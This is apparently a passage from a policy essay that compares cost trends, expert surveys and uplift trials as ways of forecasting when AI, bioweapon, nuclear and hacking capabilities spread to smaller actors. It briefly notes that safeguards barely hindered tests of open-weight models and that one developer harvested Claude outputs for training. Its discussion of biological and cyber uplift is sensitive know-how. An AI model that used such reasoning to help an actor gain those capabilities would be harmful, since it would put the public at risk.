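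Epoch AI's essay describes a more extreme possibility, in which software improves very fast and others can easily copy the improvements. Soon after the best models can help beginners make biological weapons, those beginners could then afford to train such models themselves. How soon depends on how fast training costs fall, which is uncertain. A model that costs $100 million to train would cost $10,000 after four years if the cost fell tenfold a year, but only after more than 13 years if it halved each year. This calculation leaves out the data and engineering skill that beginners would also need.

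The argument is stronger for open-weight models, because once one company has paid for the training, everyone else can use the model. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. Based on the 2026 measurements, a capability could be available to anyone with a suitable computer well under a year after it appears in a closed model, if open-weight developers keep pace and choose to release it.

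### What could slow or blunt the spread

Defenders can use the stronger closed models first. AISI describes the lag before open models catch up as preparation time, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading companies could use it to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This works only if people install the fixes in time. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model had turned published security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates. A better model may not help defenders much in other fields, possibly including biology, where Pilz and colleagues note that a more capable AI may not easily find a cure for something a weaker one helped to design.

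Open-weight models help defenders too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts them, used one of them, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during the breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

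A developer that runs its own model can also restrict access by monitoring users, banning some of them or withdrawing the model. But these restrictions fail if another developer releases the weights of an equally capable model. As of August 2026, the American government's voluntary reviews reportedly did not cover open-weight models. Developers that are behind can also train their own models on a restricted model's outputs. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

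Hardware costs may slow the fall in price. Memory became scarce and more expensive in 2026, and by May it made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. That could help explain why Zhu found no fall in prices in the first half of the year. Expensive memory is unlikely to stop the decline for long, because better software has lowered prices more than better chips have. Epoch AI still estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, though in spurts.

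The most important objection is that the remaining barriers may not be in software. Like cheaper DNA, cheaper AI saves little on a project that spends most of its money on other things. AI can change what kind of actor can carry out such a project only by reducing those other costs, for instance by doing the work of scarce specialists. It can already do much of that work in a computer network, but much less in a laboratory.

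## How the forecasting methods compare across the cases

The table below lists the main forecasts from all four fields. In the last column, "too high" means a smaller actor did what the forecast implied only a larger one could do. "Too low" means the forecaster expected smaller actors to do something most of them could not.

| Forecast | Made in | Method | Predicted | Actual | Error | Actor tier |
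|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium plant (MAUD Committee) | 1941 | Bottom-up estimate | $20 million | At least $870 million | More than 40 times too low | Right |
| First atomic bomb (Compton's committee) | 1941 | Expert judgement | Late 1944 to late 1945 | July 1945 | None | Right |
| Soviet bomb (CIA) | 1948 | American project as a timetable | Mid-1953 | August 1949 | Nearly 4 years too late | Right |
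| Number of nuclear states (Kennedy) | 1963 | Expert judgement | 15 or 20 in 1975 | 7 | Two to three times too high | Right |
| Ten-hour DES machine (first workshop) | 1976 | Bottom-up estimate | $72 million in 1990 | About $1.5 million in 1998 | Probably at least 20 times too high | Too high |
| DES key with $10,000 of chips (Blaze and colleagues) | 1996 | Bottom-up estimate and trend | Under a week in 2006 | Nearly 9 days | About a year too early | Right |
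| Breaking an early RSA key (Rivest) | 1977 | Calculation from a slow method | 40 quadrillion years | 8 months, ending in 1994 | Vastly too long | Too high |
| Factoring a 1,024-bit number (Brent) | 2000 | Trend extrapolation | 2018 | None known | At least 8 years too early | Not stated |
| SHA-1 collision (Walker) | 2012 | Bottom-up estimate and trend | $69,000 in 2020 | $11,000 | 6 times too high | Right, but slightly late |
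| Writing a base of DNA | 2003 | Trend extrapolation | $0.03 in 2014 | $0.15 | 5 to 6 times too low | Not stated |
| Home molecular laboratories (Carlson) | 2003 | Expert judgement | "Not far off" | Some community laboratories | No date to check | Too low |
| Cyberweapons after Stuxnet (Kello) | By 2014 | Expert judgement | Widely affordable | Hacking tools spread, sabotage hardly did | No date to check | Half right |
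| Length of hacking tasks AI can do (AISI's faster curve) | 2026 | Trend extrapolation | 52 minutes in May 2026 | At least 8 hours | More than 9 times too low | Not stated |
| AI matches virologists on a test (panel of 68) | By early 2025 | Expert elicitation | After 2030 | April 2025 | At least 5 years too late | Not stated |
| Beginners who finish laboratory tasks with AI (panel of 77) | 2025 | Expert elicitation | 27% | 5.2% | 5 times too high | Too low |

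The rows on DNA prices and AI hacking show what a forecaster would have predicted by extending the figures available at the time. Nobody published either prediction.

The four nuclear forecasts all got the tier right, but this was easy because each was about states from the start. In the other fields, predicting the price accurately did not guarantee the right tier. The DNA trend was off by a factor of five or six, a good result for an 11-year forecast, but people who inferred from falling prices that amateurs would soon do advanced laboratory work were wrong.

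In the dispute over DES, the errors also tended to favor the forecaster's own side. Critics of the short key usually underestimated the cost of an attack, and the officials and companies defending it overestimated the cost.

### Estimates built from parts

A bottom-up estimate needs a complete list of parts and a measured cost for each. Blaze and colleagues had a measured cost for programmable chips but not for custom ones, which is probably why only their programmable-chip estimate was close.

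A list of requirements can also mislead about cost. Ord's diagram of the requirements for the first atomic bomb shows some steps as necessary and others as alternatives. The first developer may have to pay for several alternative routes, so the cost of a single route is closer to the follower cost.

These estimates tend to be too low because any part the forecaster forgets adds to the true cost. Experience does not always correct this. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) cites research showing that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades, even though the industry was building plants during that time and could see what they cost.

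The method's main advantage is that other people can check each step. When Schneier published Walker's estimate for SHA-1, readers found large errors in it the same day. One reader then estimated that the attack would cost about $19,000 using Bitcoin-mining machines, while admitting that those machines could not run it. That figure was far too low for the time, but anyone could see why because the reader had explained the reasoning.

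### Extending a trend

Trend extrapolation needs several years of prices for a product that stays roughly the same. Farmer and Lafond worked out how accurate such forecasts are likely to be, using 53 technologies from transistors to beer. For each past year they pretended not to know the future, extended the trend of the previous five yearly changes and compared the result with what happened. This gave them more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. In the simplest version of their model, the error grows like this:

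Ξ(*τ*) = (*m* − 1) ÷ (*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*² ÷ *m*)

Here *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. Ξ is the expected squared error in the logarithm of the cost, relative to the technology's usual year-to-year variation. The term *τ* reflects random shocks, which add up over time. The term *τ*² ÷ *m* comes from misjudging the slope, which adds more error the further the forecaster extends the line. The fraction in front accounts for the forecaster also having to estimate the yearly variation from a short record.

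The DNA trend in the table used four years of prices, from 1999 to 2003, and ran for 11 more. The formula gives a typical error of:

√(3 × (11 + 121 ÷ 4)) = about 11 times the yearly variation

The typical error of a forecast based on 16 years of past prices would have been less than five times the yearly variation. Few new technologies have a record that long when people first worry about them.

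Actual squared errors were about twice as large as this simple formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this in a forecast for solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, to $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Their figures imply a central forecast of about $0.15 for 2030, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.18. Even with 33 years of data, the top of the range is some 60 times the bottom. They estimated about a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

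Technologies that improve quickly are harder to predict. DNA sequencing improved the fastest of the 53 technologies and varied the most. Its progress in a given year typically differed from the trend by a factor of 2.3, compared with less than 1.2 for solar panels. In forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, progress also tended to be slower than the trend, although there are few data at that distance. The price of writing DNA and the record for factoring both lagged their trends in this way.

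Some economists think that experience drives costs down more than the passing of time does. Wright's law, which dates from 1936, holds that cost falls as total production grows. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested it against five other rules on 62 technologies. Wright's law made the best forecasts, but a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a steady percentage each year, was close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows at a steady rate too. If cost falls in proportion to e^(−*at*) and total production grows in proportion to e^(*gt*), then

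cost is proportional to (total production)^(−*a* ÷ *g*)

which is Wright's law. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one rule gives a forecast that is too high or too low, the other usually does as well, by a similar amount. A forecaster who gets the same answer from both should therefore not be much more confident. Wright's law also requires production figures, which are public for solar panels but rarely for weapons.

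Better curves would not have prevented the mistake about DNA, because its price was not the main obstacle.

### Asking experts

Experts can take into account things that have no price, but their record on costs is poor. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked past surveys of energy experts and forecasts based on Moore's law and Wright's law against actual costs in 2019. The formulas came closer, though both approaches expected too little progress for almost every technology. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the formulas did, which suggests overconfidence.

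The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered a wider range of subjects, with 169 superforecasters and specialists predicting developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

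Superforecasters and specialists underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. For hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median forecasts for the 2024 price were $4.50 a kilogram from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what superforecasters expected.

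Individual forecasters did not beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was a good deal more accurate, but it did not clearly beat the program either. The choice of questions favored the program somewhat, since many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were better in some respects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI and expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for the top score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Their forecast was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of problems from professional hacking competitions, and they expected AI companies to earn about half of what the companies actually earned.

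The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI concludes that they underestimated how much AI could help people without expertise. This conclusion may be too strong, because the rating is a company's judgement and Active Site's trial that summer found no clear benefit for beginners in a laboratory. The forecasters could have been wrong about the rating but fairly close about how much AI helps beginners, at least for the models in the trial.

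Superforecasters have done worst at predicting AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public expected the least progress, AI experts were closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. An earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), had a similar result. After a year, machine learning researchers had become better at judging their own uncertainty, while superforecasters still expected too little progress. Yet superforecasters came closest in predicting the result of Active Site's laboratory trial. A good record on one kind of question evidently does not carry over to another, although the comparison for the laboratory trial comes from one small survey.

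The tournament found no meaningful link between accuracy on the resolved questions and views on the risk of a catastrophe by 2100, so short-term scores are little help in deciding whose long-term warnings to believe. Parry and colleagues looked for a similar link among the people who had best predicted the laboratory trial. The 15 most accurate put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel, a small difference relative to the range of the panel's estimates.

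AI systems may soon make expert surveys much cheaper. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots were statistically tied. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the things AI has yet to prove it can do, and much of what is known about expert opinion on AI and biology comes from such forecasts.

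### Exercises and trials

Demonstration exercises and uplift trials measure what people can do, but only against the barriers their organisers include. A demonstration exercise needs only one capable team. If that team succeeds, similar teams probably could too, but one success doesn't show how likely a less capable team is to succeed. A failure may only mean that the organisers chose the wrong people.

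Building EFF's DES machine omitted much less of the real task than the Nth Country Experiment did, because EFF had to supply everything an attacker would need, while the experiment's physicists never had to obtain nuclear material.

A trial can measure a success rate, but it needs enough people. If 5% of beginners succeed without AI, a trial needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 10% at the usual standard of statistical significance. Active Site had fewer than 80 in each. Its designers had based the trial's size on a forecast of much higher success rates and a wide gap between the groups, and that forecast was wrong. If it had been right, about 66 people in each group would have been enough by the same calculation.

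Researchers also need expert judgement to estimate risk from a trial result. The panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed expected the risk of an outbreak to rise much less than beginners' success in the laboratory, but no experiment has tested that relationship.

Exercises and trials also describe only the year in which they take place. To forecast a later year, a forecaster has to combine their results with a trend or an opinion, and the forecast then has the weaknesses of that method too.

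### Material, computing, skill and information

Experts predict some kinds of technology better than others. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology around 2020, and asked ten senior US Army scientists whether the forecasts had come true. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about technologies for gathering and handling information scored 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection scored 0.65. In an earlier study that they cite, about 80% of the computer and communications forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 were right, but fewer than half of those in other fields were.

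These scores depend heavily on the standard. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if anybody had a working system by the date. Fye and others, whom they cite, required the event to fall within 30% of the predicted time, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years. Only 14% of forecasts made more than ten years ahead passed. Two of the five dated forecasts in the first table would meet that standard, the one for the first atomic bomb and the one for a DES key in 2006.

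The distinction between information and physical technology is also too broad to predict who will have a capability. It is more useful to group the cases by what kept people from acquiring the capability. The next table compares what a forecaster could have concluded from the cost figures and from the type of barrier.

| Capability | Main barrier | Tier suggested by the cost figures | Tier suggested by the barrier | What happened |
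|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1941 | Scarce material | States and a few large companies | States | States only |
| Breaking DES, 1976 | Computing | States | Smaller groups, once chips got cheaper | A charity did it in 1998 |
| Making a virus from DNA, early 2000s | Skill | Almost anyone, before long | Trained specialists | Specialised laboratories |
| Advanced hacking tools, 2013 | Information that others can copy | A few rich states | Anyone who gets a copy | Poorer states and criminals |
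| Sabotage like Stuxnet, after 2010 | Knowledge of one target | States | States with spies | Almost entirely states |

The type of barrier suggested the right tier in all five rows. The cost figures clearly suggested it only for Stuxnet, though they were not far off for the bomb.

This comparison makes forecasting from barriers look more reliable than it was, because the main barrier is easier to identify in hindsight. Some people did identify it in time, as Bohr did for the bomb in 1939 and an American advisory board did for synthetic viruses in 2006. But others disagreed, and often the dispute was entirely about which barrier mattered, as it was between Lindsay and Kello over Stuxnet. A forecaster can also identify the right barrier and misjudge how hard it is to overcome, as the CIA did with Soviet uranium.

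Research on energy offers some independent support. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that experts are poor at estimating the future cost of new technologies but can reliably judge how complex a design is and how much each unit has to be adapted to its site. Researchers used such ratings to estimate how fast costs should fall for onshore wind and two kinds of solar power. Their ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83 to 100%. The cases here differ in the same features. A DES machine consists of many identical chips, whereas an attack like Stuxnet has to fit one plant.

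A forecaster also needs to know how much of a capability consists of information, because that part can be stolen. Soviet spies obtained about 10,000 typed pages about the atomic bomb. According to Ord, this is often thought to have saved the Soviet Union one to two years. He estimates that important ideas leaked from the British and American programmes within about two months to two years of each breakthrough. But the Soviets still had to build an industry, whereas the people who reused the NSA's stolen hacking tool had hardly anything left to do.

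A barrier can also change type, as skill did when companies began selling genes by mail order and when AI took over some of the work of hackers. A 2017 judgment that skill was the main barrier to hacking would have been right for several years and then increasingly wrong. The type of barrier is also not enough to predict when it will be overcome. In 1976, someone who knew that DES was protected only by the amount of computing needed to break it could have predicted that small groups would eventually break it, but not whether that would take five years or thirty.

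### Famous cases and missing ones

All these comparisons use famous cases, and forecasts often become famous for being badly wrong, so the errors in the first table are probably larger than usual. People would hardly remember Rivest's 40 quadrillion years if the message had stayed secret. People also easily forget feared dangers that never arrived, which makes it look as though dangerous technologies nearly always get cheaper.

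The general studies reduce this problem but still have gaps. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs were not clearly falling, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find, and people are more likely to keep long records of products that succeed. Kott and Perconti left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They also point out that they could not count the technologies that nobody predicted, and failing to predict a technology may be the most dangerous kind of mistake.

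The public record also omits secret programmes. If an intelligence agency broke DES in 1985, the recorded first-build date is wrong, but it is still true that a small group could break it by 1998. Secret successes by criminals or terrorists would be more serious, because a capability would already have reached a lower tier than the record shows. This is unlikely for nuclear weapons, which are hard to build without leaving signs, but quite possible for forged signatures or stolen messages, where the attacker gains most if nobody notices.

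Four fields are also too few to establish a rule. If the type of barrier had pointed to the right tier in all four, and the fields were independent, a standard calculation gives a lower limit for the rule's true success rate:

0.05^(1 ÷ 4) = 0.47

Even a perfect score would therefore be consistent, at the 95% level, with a rule that is right slightly less than half the time. The evidence is weaker still because the fields are not independent and the rule was fitted to cases whose outcomes were already known. Adding the dozens of technologies in the general studies does not solve this, since none of those studies recorded who could afford or use the technologies. Kott and Perconti, for example, counted a technology as available as soon as one country had it.
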